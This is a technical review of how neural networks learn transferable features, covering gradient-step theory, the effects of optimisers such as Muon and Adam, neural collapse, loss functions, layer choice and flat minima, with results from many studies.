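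If the starting weights are small, c₁ grows until it is much larger than c₂. A linear probe can still find b₂ if the activations contain no noise, but a little noise will hide it. If the starting weights are large, b₂ stays easy to read. Training does not make b₂ easier to read in either case. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would gradually erase b₂, because nothing in the loss restores it.

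### How one gradient step finds the relevant directions

Training does improve features when the two tasks share directions. The clearest proof comes from Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*. The input has d independent Gaussian coordinates, but the target depends on only r directions among them:

f*(x) = g(u₁·x, …, u_r·x),

where g is a polynomial of degree p. Neither the directions nor the polynomial is known in advance.

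In the lazy regime, learning such a target takes about d^p examples, however few directions matter, because the random features can't concentrate on the relevant ones. Damian and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons can do much better if its features move. The training has four stages:

1. Subtract the average and the best linear fit from the targets, and choose starting weights for which the network outputs zero.
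2. Take one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with enough weight decay to cancel their starting values. Each neuron's new weights are then a multiple of its gradient.
3. Give the neurons new random biases.
4. Freeze the hidden weights and train only the head.

The gradient in the second stage contains the information about the relevant directions. For a neuron with starting weights w, this gradient is approximately a multiple of Hw, where H is the matrix of the target's second derivatives, averaged over inputs. The target doesn't change along irrelevant directions, so its second derivatives there are zero, and Hw is a combination of the relevant ones.

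Suppose the target is x₁x₂ in 100 dimensions. The only second derivative that isn't zero is the mixed one for x₁ and x₂, which equals 1, so

H(w₁, w₂, w₃, …, w₁₀₀) = (w₂, w₁, 0, …, 0).

A single gradient step removes the other 98 coordinates from every neuron, apart from small corrections. This leaves random features for a two-dimensional problem, which the head can solve easily.

Estimating H from examples takes about d²r of them, and the whole procedure takes about d²r + dr^p. The saving is large even for modest numbers. With d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, and ignoring constants, the counts are:

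| Method | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy regime | d^p | 100,000,000 |
| Feature learning | d²r + dr^p | 21,600 |
| New task on the same directions, training only the head | r^p | 16 |

The last row is the transfer result. Learning a second polynomial of degree p on the same directions takes a number of examples that doesn't depend on d. The growth of the numbers in the table matters more than their exact values, which are larger in reality because of the constants.

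The theorem assumes that H has rank r, which means that the average second derivatives must span every relevant direction. The target x₁x₂x₃ doesn't meet this condition. Its second derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂ is x₃, which averages to zero. The other second derivatives also average to zero, so H is zero and the main term of the gradient vanishes. For some targets that fail in this way, Damian and colleagues prove a lower bound which suggests that gradient-based training needs at least about d^(p/2) examples.

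Pre-training can get around this obstacle. In one experiment, the downstream target was a cubic polynomial of a single direction, with an average second derivative of zero. The pre-training target used the same direction but also had a quadratic part that revealed that direction. After about d² pre-training examples, the head made progress on the cubic with only a few new examples. With little pre-training, it needed about d³ new examples.

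The proof also implies that if the downstream task depends on x₃ and the pre-training task doesn't, the hidden layer has discarded nearly everything needed for the downstream task. A lazy network would do better in that case, since it keeps some information about every coordinate.

Nobody trains a real network by taking a single giant step and then freezing the features. Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, prove that the hidden weights also converge to the relevant directions over many small SGD steps with weight decay. They too assume Gaussian inputs and a single hidden layer. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about this kind of theory and treat solvable models as a source of intuition about realistic networks, which seems appropriate.

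### The order depends on the optimiser

Plain gradient descent is only one way to train a network. Adam, long the default for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients still move quickly. Muon, a newer method that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, splits the update to each weight matrix into singular directions and makes the update equally large in each direction.

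Muon's rule removes the advantage of strong modes. In the two-layer linear network, a simplified version of Muon makes p and q grow at a constant speed until the mode is complete, so a grows in proportion to t². A mode of strength 1 then takes half as long to complete as a mode of strength 4. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examined how this affects what networks can reuse.

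One of their tasks had seven input sources and seven output channels connected by a shared hidden layer. Each source used its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to produce the vector that stood for the number. It trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and channel. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers on the pairings left out of training, and its hidden layer had an approximate rank of four, which is all the task requires. The Muon network's hidden layer had a much higher rank, and the network had memorised the pairings separately.

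A small transformer gave a similar result. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but after training with Muon it did this poorly. These experiments nearly isolate the effect of the training procedure, because the data and architecture stay the same and, in the first experiment, both networks fit the training data perfectly. But both tasks were designed to have a simple shared structure, which favours a low-rank solution.

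A preference for simple patterns can also hurt performance. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem in which one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. Gradient descent aligned every neuron with the horizontal direction and learned a straight boundary. Adam used both directions and learned a bent boundary, closer to the best possible one. The proof covers Adam without momentum (the running average of past gradients). Networks trained with Adam also did better than those trained with SGD on six benchmark datasets with misleading cues, such as backgrounds that usually match the label.

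Whether the simple pattern is the misleading one depends on the data. Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed which digit it was. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape and reached a higher best accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, it became the stronger pattern, and Muon did better.

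The most direct evidence on transfer favours Muon. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, pre-trained two image classifiers on ImageNet and two language models (124 million and 354 million parameters) on web text. They then trained linear classifiers on the frozen image features and fine-tuned the language models. Muon's features transferred better than Adam's in every setting, and better than SGD's in the image classifiers; SGD couldn't train the language models effectively. Muon's activations also had a higher effective rank, which means they spread more evenly over many directions.

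Part of this advantage may come from Muon fitting the training data better, since it trains faster and Ruan and colleagues gave each optimiser the same training budget instead of training each to the same final loss. They prove that Muon's features have a higher effective rank than Adam's at equal loss, but only in a simplified one-layer problem.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Low-rank features are enough when the new task has exactly the structure of the old one, as with the unseen pairings. Real downstream tasks are more varied, and some need directions that reduce the pre-training loss only slightly, so an optimiser that also learns those directions has an advantage. This explanation would fit both sets of results, but nobody has tested it by varying the overlap between tasks while holding the loss fixed. The randomness of SGD may add another bias, towards flat minima, where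 small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

### Patterns that are large but not useful

The argument so far depends on the patterns that reduce the loss fastest being useful. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) shows that they may not be when a network learns to reproduce images pixel by pixel. Such a network, called an autoencoder, compresses the image into a vector and rebuilds the image from it.

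The linear theory explains the problem. Since the target is the input itself, a direction's contribution to the loss depends on how much the pixels vary along it. For a direction with variance λ, the equation for two small layers becomes

da/dt = 2λa(1 − a)/τ,

so the time to get halfway is proportional to 1/λ. A direction with a thousandth of the variance takes a thousand times as long. In natural photographs, the directions with the most variance mainly carry broad areas of light and colour, while the edges and textures that help to identify an object account for little of it.

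Balestriero and LeCun trained classifiers on filtered images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. When they kept only the directions with the most pixel variance, which explain 90% of the total, the classifier reached 45% accuracy. When they kept only the directions with the least, which explain about 20%, a new classifier reached 55%. Autoencoders learned the high-variance directions first and the low-variance ones much later. The mismatch between what autoencoders learn first and what helps classification was small for images without backgrounds, and it grew with more realistic pictures and finer classes.

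The team also trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. One member of each pair also had to predict the class from its internal vector. The two could reach the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, even though classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. An autoencoder could therefore learn useful features and still reconstruct images well, but the reconstruction loss did little to produce those features.

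Changing the prediction task can improve the features. Masked autoencoders are trained to fill in missing patches of an image, and Balestriero and LeCun report that masking raises accuracy on ImageNet from about 50% to 74%. Adding Gaussian noise to the pixels doesn't help, at least in the linear theory, because it adds the same variance in every direction and so leaves the order of the directions unchanged. The best patch size for masking differed between datasets, and some masks made the features worse.

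Predicting labels avoids much of this problem because the strength of a mode depends on its correlation with the label. A bright sky that is equally common in every class has a strength of zero, however many pixels it covers. But any other feature that is irrelevant to the label also has a strength of zero, even if it would be useful for another task.

Text may avoid the problem for a different reason. It contains little that resembles pixel noise, because people have already chosen which distinctions to write down, and the largest directions in word co-occurrence correspond to recognisable topics. Predicting the next word also requires inferring something missing from its context, which is more like filling in a masked patch than copying an image. Gradient descent should still learn rare but useful distinctions late, because it first learns patterns that are common and reduce the loss a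 lot. Balestriero and LeCun tested only images. A comparable experiment on text would need to remove the largest directions from a corpus and measure what a new model could still learn.

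## Why do features trained on one set of labels serve other labels?

Features trained on one set of labels are useful for another if both sets depend on the same properties of the input. They can also be useful if training preserves information about the properties that only the new labels depend on. Gradient descent strengthens the feature directions that correlate with the training labels, so training on a thousand varied labels strengthens many more directions than the very few strengthened by training on a single yes-or-no label.

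### What many varied classes require

Fur helps an image classifier identify hundreds of the animals among its thousand classes, and gradient descent favours such shared properties over a separate detector for each class. In the linear networks of the previous section, the squared strengths of tasks that depend on the same input direction add up, so a hundred classes that each depend on fur with a strength of 0.1 act like one task with a strength of 1. With a starting value of 0.001, the network is halfway to learning about fur after 3.5τ, compared with 23τ for one such class alone. A new class that depends on fur can then use the existing feature.

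Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, work out when training tasks cover enough properties. They assume that every task applies its own simple head to the same ideal encoder. If no training task uses a property, an encoder without that property fits the training tasks equally well, and a new task that needs the property will fail. The training tasks are diverse if every alternative encoder satisfies

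extra loss on the worst new task ≤ (average extra loss on the training tasks)/ν + ε.

The extra loss is how much worse the alternative encoder does than the ideal one, even with the best head for each task. A larger ν means more diverse tasks, and ε is a small allowance for error.

With linear heads, ν depends on how well the tasks' head vectors cover the feature space. Suppose there are two features and two tasks. If each task uses only one feature, and not the same one, the head vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and ν is about 0.5. If the vectors are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), both tasks rely almost entirely on the first feature, and ν is about 0.01. The same training error then allows an error on a new task fifty times as large as in the first case. In the three-bit example, the only task vector is (1, 0, 0), so ν is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing about b₂.

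When the training tasks are diverse and training data are plentiful, the number of examples needed for a new task depends only on the head. If the input has 1,000 dimensions and the encoder reduces them to 10 features, a linear classifier needs roughly a hundredth as many examples as it would without the encoder. The theorem behind this result covers many separate tasks, so it applies only by analogy to one task with many classes, such as ImageNet. Proofs that labels can reveal latent factors also require diversity, in this case among the class directions.

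### Fewer and coarser ImageNet labels

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) tested how many classes a network needs. They kept all 1.2 million training pictures but merged classes using WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. They trained AlexNet, an eight-layer network, on each set of labels, then fine-tuned it to find objects in PASCAL pictures and to sort SUN pictures into 397 kinds of scene.

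| Pre-training labels | PASCAL objects (mean average precision) | SUN scenes (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 58.3 | 52.2% |
| 127 coarse classes | 55.5 | 48.7% |
| None (random weights, from earlier studies) | 41.3 | 35.7% |

The coarse labels kept about four fifths of the benefit of pre-training. Using 486 classes lowered performance by only 1.7 points on PASCAL and 0.8 on SUN, and raised it by 0.6 on a third task, recognising actions. The number of classes also made little difference when the number of pictures was fixed at 500,000. Training on 500 classes with 1,000 pictures each gave 57.1 on PASCAL, compared with 57.0 for 1,000 classes with 500 pictures each.

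Features can transfer almost as well when the two tasks share no classes. When Huh and colleagues removed every ImageNet class that also appears in PASCAL, 771 classes remained and the PASCAL score fell only from 58.3 to 57.8. But related classes do seem to matter. The team divided ImageNet into mostly inanimate objects and mostly living things, then tested pre-trained networks on one half by retraining only the last layer. Pre-training on that half alone worked better than pre-training on both. When they divided the classes at random, so that both halves included dogs, pre-training on both halves helped. This fits the theory that tasks help each other when they depend on similar input directions, but the network they used, AlexNet, may also have been too small to learn both halves well.

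The network trained on 127 coarse classes could still tell many of the original fine classes apart, even though its labels didn't require it to. When the team classified each picture by its nearest neighbours in the feature space, accuracy on fine classes was only about 15% lower than with a network trained on the fine labels. So a network trained only to recognise monkeys can still learn much of what distinguishes macaques from other monkeys.

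Labels can be too coarse to produce good features for finer labels. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) reports that training a network on 11 coarse ImageNet classes gave worse features for the 1,000 fine classes than training it to tell individual pictures apart without class labels. Combining the two tasks raised the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same fine class from 42.8% to 51.4%.

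Huh and colleagues tested only AlexNet, and they fine-tuned their networks for the main comparisons. Fine-tuning can hide differences between features. Their coarse labels still described the pictures, unlike the random labels discussed in a later section.

### Neural collapse

If a classifier trains for long enough, it can lose the distinctions within each class. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described what often happens when training continues after a network classifies every training example correctly. They called it neural collapse, and Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, summarises its four parts:

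- The last-layer vectors of each class gather around their average.
- The class averages move to equal distances from one another, as far apart as possible.
- The head's vector for each class lines up with that class's average.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest average.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure the gathering for two classes as

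V = (variance within class 1 + variance within class 2) / (2 × squared distance between the class averages).

If both variances are 1, V is 0.01 when the averages are 10 apart and 0.25 when they are 2 apart. Complete collapse means V is zero.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, use a simple example to show what complete collapse would do to transfer. Suppose we merge ten equally common classes of pictures into two groups of five, such as animals and objects, and train a network to tell the groups apart until it maps every picture to one of two points. We then freeze the features and try to recover the ten original classes. All five kinds of animal have the same vector, so any classifier must give them the same answer and can be right about only one. The same is true of the objects, so accuracy can't exceed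 20%. The representation holds one bit, but identifying one of ten classes takes about 3.3 bits. This is the same one-bit encoder that the information bottleneck would favour.

Real networks don't collapse this completely on new pictures. In experiments on five image datasets, Hui and colleagues found that variance within classes often became very small on the training pictures but stayed well above zero on test pictures. The test result matters more for transfer because a downstream task usually involves pictures the network hasn't seen.

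### Collapse can help or hurt

Galanti and colleagues argue that collapse helps with new classes. They treat the training classes as a random sample from a larger population of classes. If a network gathers together the members of each of many sampled classes, it should do the same for new classes from that population. They prove that the average V for new classes is at most the average V for the training classes plus terms that shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of training classes. The proof requires that the encoder never places the averages of two classes too close together.

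A small V makes it possible to learn from few examples. Suppose a classifier estimates each new class's average from n examples and picks the nearest average. With k classes, its expected error is at most

16(k − 1) · V · (1 + 1/n).

For five classes with five examples each, the bound on the error is 7.7% when V = 0.001 and 77% when V = 0.01. Random guessing has an error of 80%, so the bound is useful only when collapse is very strong.

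In their experiments, Galanti and colleagues trained networks on 5 to 60 classes and tested them on other classes from the same datasets. With more training classes, V rose on the training classes and fell on the new ones, and accuracy from five examples per class improved. In a follow-up paper, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) acknowledge that the earlier assumptions about the encoder may be hard to justify in practice. Without those assumptions, they prove a weaker result, that the few-example error itself carries over to new classes, but they describe these bounds as typically loose too.

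Hui and colleagues found the opposite relationship. They trained a network to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal in CIFAR-10, saved it at several points, and fine-tuned each saved version to name all eight kinds. Versions with more collapse on the training pictures reached lower accuracy. They got the same result with a network trained to tell odd digits from even ones and then fine-tuned to name the digits. The more collapsed versions had also trained for longer, so something else about long training may have contributed to the lower accuracy.

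Much of the disagreement comes from the different target tasks. Galanti and colleagues test new classes that are about as detailed as the old ones. If training on dogs and horses removes differences in pose and lighting, it will probably help the network recognise foxes. Hui and colleagues split the old classes into subclasses, so the network needs the differences that collapse removes. The same network could therefore become better at recognising foxes and worse at telling beagles from terriers.

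The two teams also measure collapse on different pictures. Hui and colleagues compare transfer with V-like scores on the training pictures, while Galanti and colleagues find that good transfer accompanies low values on the new classes. Their best-transferring networks had less collapse on the training classes. So in both studies, strong collapse on the training data does not indicate good transfer. Transfer is better when the new classes form tight, separate groups, and training on many classes makes this more likely.

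### Better losses, worse features

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested the trade-off on ImageNet. They trained a 50-layer image classifier eight times with each of nine losses. Some losses were variations on cross-entropy, such as label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. They then froze the last-layer features and trained linear classifiers on them for eight other datasets.

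Class separation here is one minus the ratio of the average distance between pictures of the same class to the average distance between all pictures. It is zero when classes overlap completely and one when each class has collapsed to a single point.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Food dishes | Car models | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
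| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Seven of the eight alternative losses gave significantly higher ImageNet accuracy than cross-entropy, and all eight gave greater class separation. Across the nine losses, those with greater class separation tended to have lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93).

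The team also varied the cosine softmax loss's temperature, which controls how large the logits can be. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 and accuracy at identifying car models fell from 38.6% to 25.7%. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of losses, because only one setting changed and accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

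The pet breeds are an exception, because label smoothing improved the result there. Of the 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes. Features with greater separation also did better when the team used them to relearn the ImageNet classes from 40,000 pictures. As with neural collapse, separation helps when the new labels match the old ones.

Better classifiers can still transfer better. In their 2018 comparison of 16 networks, Kornblith and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.99) with the accuracy of linear classifiers on other datasets when the training methods were comparable. A better architecture can improve the features for both the training task and other tasks, while a loss that separates the training classes more strongly can improve them for the training task but make them worse for others.

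Class separation is also an imperfect measure of what a linear probe can extract from the features. Multiplying all the features by an invertible matrix can change the separation without changing how well an unpenalised linear probe performs. In *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, Xu and Liu (2023) found another problem when they trained a 50-layer classifier on ImageNet. The variance within classes shrank along the directions that separate the class averages but grew in the other directions. A network can therefore predict its training labels with more confidence while its features keep other details in directions that aren't used to predict those labels.

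Xu and Liu propose a measure based on the share of the features' variance that lies between classes. Multiplying the features by an invertible matrix doesn't change the measure. In two sets of experiments with this classifier, it was the only one of four measures that consistently predicted how well linear probes did on ten other datasets. But it can indicate complete collapse while variance remains in directions perpendicular to the class averages, so it doesn't measure everything a new task could use.

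### Why the last layer is often not the best

Strong class separation does most of its damage in the last layers of the network. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained with different losses and found consistent differences only in the last third of the layers. Fine-tuning changes those layers, which explains why fine-tuning nearly removed the differences in transfer. On car models, the squared-error network's accuracy rose from 15.3% with a linear classifier to 91.4% after fine-tuning, while the cross-entropy network's rose from 60.3% to 91.3%. Hui and colleagues also saw collapse begin in the last hidden layer of a small network and reach earlier layers later and less completely.

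Language models show a similar pattern. In layer-by-layer tests by Skean and colleagues, the best intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, by an average of 2% to 16% depending on the model. The best layer was often near the middle. They found this in transformers trained to predict the next token, in BERT, which fills in missing words, and in Mamba. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores exaggerates its advantage somewhat, but is unlikely to explain gains near 16%.

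Skean and colleagues also measured how widely the vectors of a text's tokens spread across different directions. In next-token predictors, the spread narrows sharply in the middle layers and then widens again, while in BERT it changes less. Image transformers that predict a picture piece by piece show the same narrowing, so Skean and colleagues attribute it to the training objective rather than the type of data. They suggest that middle layers balance keeping useful information against discarding noise. The match in depth is only weak evidence for this, since many other things also change from layer to layer.

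A simpler explanation combines two effects from earlier sections. Further computation makes information easier for a linear probe to read, but later layers specialise in the training task and can drop information that only other tasks need. The best layer for a new task is the last one before the loss from specialisation exceeds the gain from further computation. There is no such loss when the new labels are the training labels, which fits Alain and Bengio's finding that an image classifier's probes kept improving towards the output. The explanation also fits Yosinski and colleagues' finding that copying seven layers hurt much more when the new classes were natural and the old ones man-made.

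Multilingual models show some of this specialisation. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which the correlation between representations of different languages grew until about three quarters of the way through the network and then declined. A model has to output a word in a particular language, so its last layers need to separate languages, even if a task such as judging a text's topic would benefit from ignoring the difference.

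The best layer therefore depends on what the last layer was trained to do. In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) compared 31 models on 30 text tasks. Most were embedding models, whose last layer is meant to be useful for comparing texts. The embedding models whose main directions of variance changed more between the input and the last layer tended to score higher. This is consistent with late layers adapting features to the training objective, and would be surprising if late layers always made features less useful.

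Jiang and colleagues also checked how many of a text's nearest neighbours stay the same from one layer to the next. In models based on next-token predictors, the neighbours became more stable towards the final layers, while in models that read text in both directions, stability hardly changed with depth. No single depth is therefore likely to be best for every architecture, and different layers have to be tested for each model and task.

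## Can models with the same loss have features of different quality?

Two models can predict almost equally well and still differ by several percentage points in the accuracy of a linear probe trained on their features for another task. Comparing models at equal loss helps separate the effect of the objective from the effect of training. If two models both reach zero KL divergence from the true probabilities, they give the same probabilities for every input, so any difference between their features must come from something other than the objective, such as the optimiser, the length of training or the architecture.

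### Three sources with a known optimum

Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text, so we can't tell when a language model trained on it has reached the lowest possible loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by generating data from three sources whose true probabilities they could calculate.

| Source | Lowest possible loss | Downstream task |
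|---|---|---|
| Random grammar with 200 tokens and 50 grammatical symbols | 3.196 | Name the symbol that covers a stretch of 32 tokens (task A), 16 tokens (task B) or 8 tokens (task C) |
| Hidden Markov model with 200 tokens and 100 states | 3.758 | Name the hidden state at the 6th or 10th position |
| Text from OPT, a small language model, limited to its 2,000 most frequent tokens | 1.865 | Judge sentiment, or whether a sentence answers a question |

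The networks learned to fill in one hidden token per sentence. On the grammar data, the team compared three encoders. The first was a transformer with 235 million weights, trained normally with AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay). The second had the same architecture but was trained adversarially to ruin its features without harming its predictions. At each step, the team fitted a linear head to some labelled downstream examples, then changed the encoder to raise that head's error on other examples while keeping the pre-training loss low. The third was a look-up table that represented each token by the list of true probabilities for that position.

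| Encoder | Pre-training loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two transformers differ by 0.002 in loss and by about 7 points in accuracy on each task. On task B, the adversarial network did worse than an ordinary network with only 9 million weights. Adversarial training requires the downstream labels, so nobody would train such a network by accident. The result proves that an encoder can predict almost perfectly and still have poor features, and that ordinary training doesn't produce such an encoder.

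The look-up table has the lowest loss but the worst features. Its outputs are the true probabilities, so it meets the conditions of the natural-task theorem perfectly, yet a linear probe does much better on the ordinary transformer. Outputting the right probabilities therefore can't fully explain why learned features are useful. The comparison may somewhat disadvantage the table, because a softmax head works with logits, and a probe on log probabilities might score differently from one on probabilities.

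These results don't contradict the proof that optimal encoders must match. The proof assumes that the models make exactly the same predictions and that there are more possible answers than dimensions. The larger transformers don't meet the second condition, because they have at least 512 dimensions and the grammar has only 200 tokens.

Downstream accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling, both on the grammar and on the text from OPT. Among networks with almost the same loss, scaling up raised the accuracy of linear probes by 6.9 points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov model and 2.0 on the OPT text. Liu and colleagues found that randomly projecting the features down to 512 dimensions made no difference to the final results, which suggests that larger networks didn't do better just because they gave the probe more numbers to work with.

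A large network can compute exactly the same function as a small one, for example by setting its extra weights to zero. Training could therefore have given the large network the same features as the small one, but it produced better ones. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that training has an implicit bias toward the more transferable solutions among those with equal loss, similar to the bias toward wide margins in linear classifiers.

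### Why SGD drifts towards flat minima

Their explanation is that training keeps moving the weights after the loss has reached its minimum. The trace of the Hessian is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. If we add random noise with variance σ² to every weight at a minimum, the loss rises by about ½σ² times the trace, so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

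The argument starts from the noise in SGD. On a single example with answer y, the gradient of the loss is −∇q/q, where q is the probability the network gives to y. The second derivative is

∇q∇qᵀ/q² − ∇²q/q.

At the optimum, q is also the true probability of y. Averaging the last term over all answers therefore gives Σ ∇²q, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. What remains is the average of ∇q∇qᵀ/q². Since the average gradient is zero at the optimum, this is exactly the covariance of the gradient noise. So

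covariance of the gradient noise = Hessian.

As a check, suppose a network with one weight w predicts that a coin will land heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If the coin is fair, the best w is 0, where the gradient is −½ after heads and +½ after tails. The variance of the gradient is then ¼, which equals the second derivative of the loss.

Even a perfect model can't predict text exactly, so this noise never disappears. To see its effect, suppose the minima form the floor of a valley. Let u be the position along the valley and v the distance from the floor, and let the loss above its minimum be ½h(u)v². The trace of the Hessian on the floor is h(u), so the valley is flatter where h is smaller.

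1. Each SGD step with learning rate η changes v by −ηhv plus noise with variance η²h, because the noise covariance equals the Hessian.
2. The pull towards the floor and the noise balance when the average of v² is about η/2.
3. The gradient along the valley is ½h′(u)v², which averages ¼ηh′(u).
4. Each step therefore moves u by about −¼η²h′(u), towards smaller h.

The sideways shaking costs more where the valley is steep, so the weights gradually slide to where it is wide. Liu and colleagues prove the general version. As the learning rate approaches zero, SGD with a batch of one follows

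dθ/dt = −¼∇Tr(H),

restricted to the surface of minima, where one unit of time is 1/η² steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, that is a million steps, and larger batches slow the drift in proportion to their size. The theorem assumes that the minima form a smooth connected surface and that training starts on it. It covers plain SGD, whereas the transformers in the table used AdamW.

The measurements agree with the prediction. When SGD training continued past convergence, the trace fell while accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the grammar and 4.0 on the hidden Markov model. On task C, the ordinary transformer had a trace of 8.01 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial one had a trace of 19.34 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Larger networks were also flatter. On the grammar, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as the networks grew, and probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

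### A case where the flattest solution transfers

None of this explains why a flat minimum should have better features. Liu and colleagues prove that it does in one artificial language, whose sentences contain equal numbers of left and right brackets. The network is trained to fill in one hidden bracket. The downstream task is to find the difference between the numbers of left and right brackets in an arbitrary string.

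One solution uses two neurons. The first outputs any surplus of left brackets, the second outputs any surplus of right brackets, and the network subtracts one from the other. Another solution uses many neurons with random weights and a head adjusted so that the sum is correct on every valid sentence. Both predict the hidden bracket perfectly, but only the first contains the count that the downstream task needs.

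The random solution is sharper because its neurons cancel one another. If an output of 3 comes from a single neuron, changing that neuron's output weight by 1% changes the total by 0.03. If it comes from two neurons that contribute 103 and −100, a 1% change to either output weight changes the total by about 1. The proof shows that the trace is smallest only when no such cancellation occurs. With the flattest encoder, a new head fitted to n labelled examples solves the downstream task perfectly with a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−n), which is 99.9% for ten examples.

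This proof and the one about SGD cover different cases. The SGD proof shows that SGD finds flat minima when the data are unpredictable, while this one shows that the flattest minimum transfers in a task where the answer is certain. The bracket network uses squared error and reaches a loss of exactly zero, at which point every example's gradient is zero and the noise that drives the drift is gone.

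### Does flatness cause better transfer?

The trace can't directly measure feature quality, because it can change when the features don't. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2017 result by Laurent Dinh and colleagues that rescaling a good network's weights can make it arbitrarily sharp. For example, if a network computes w₂w₁x, with x = 1, a target of 1 and a loss of half the squared error, the trace is w₁² + w₂². When both weights are 1, the trace is 2. When w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the trace is about 100, but the network computes the same function and a linear probe can read its hidden feature equally well.

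Flatness might still matter among the networks that training produces. The best way to find out is to change it deliberately, as Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, using sharpness-aware minimisation. At each update, this method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

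They then fine-tuned the models and measured how much the original pre-training loss rose. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the rise should be about

½ΔᵀHΔ,

so it depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the loss curves in that direction. In a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on computer code, the loss rose by 0.1 with the sharpness-aware method and by 0.5 with AdamW, at the same fine-tuning loss. The advantage persisted when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pre-training loss. The formula usually overestimated the damage, but curvature in the direction of fine-tuning was indeed lower.

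The method also worked on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. Training with the method for another 50 billion tokens reduced forgetting by 22% to 35% on three fine-tuning datasets, though it didn't help on a fourth, which was about music.

Changing the learning rate can also change flatness. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pre-training because that lowers the loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept it constant after a short warm-up instead. Their models ended pre-training with a loss 0.071 higher than that of the best conventional models at 1 billion parameters, and 0.127 higher at 8 billion. After fine-tuning on instructions, however, they scored on average 0.3 points higher at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points higher at 8 billion. The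 conventional 1-billion-parameter models had traces two to three times as large, and across all the models of that size, the trace correlated negatively with the score after fine-tuning (r = −0.71). That correlation is based on only a few models, which also differed in loss.

The link between the learning rate and sharpness isn't fully reliable either. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) tested it on the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. Lowering the learning rate was expected to raise sharpness, but sharpness stayed about the same as in a run with a constant rate and fell slightly in both. The test lasted only 2,000 steps, which the paper describes as probably too short.

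In the fine-tuning experiments of *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), flatter models at the same loss tended to be slightly better at following general instructions (rank correlation −0.19 between trace and score) but worse at the task they were fine-tuned on (+0.34). The link with instruction following was strongest when the optimiser changed. Across eight models fine-tuned with Muon or AdamW, instruction following had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the trace, compared with −0.36 with the loss.

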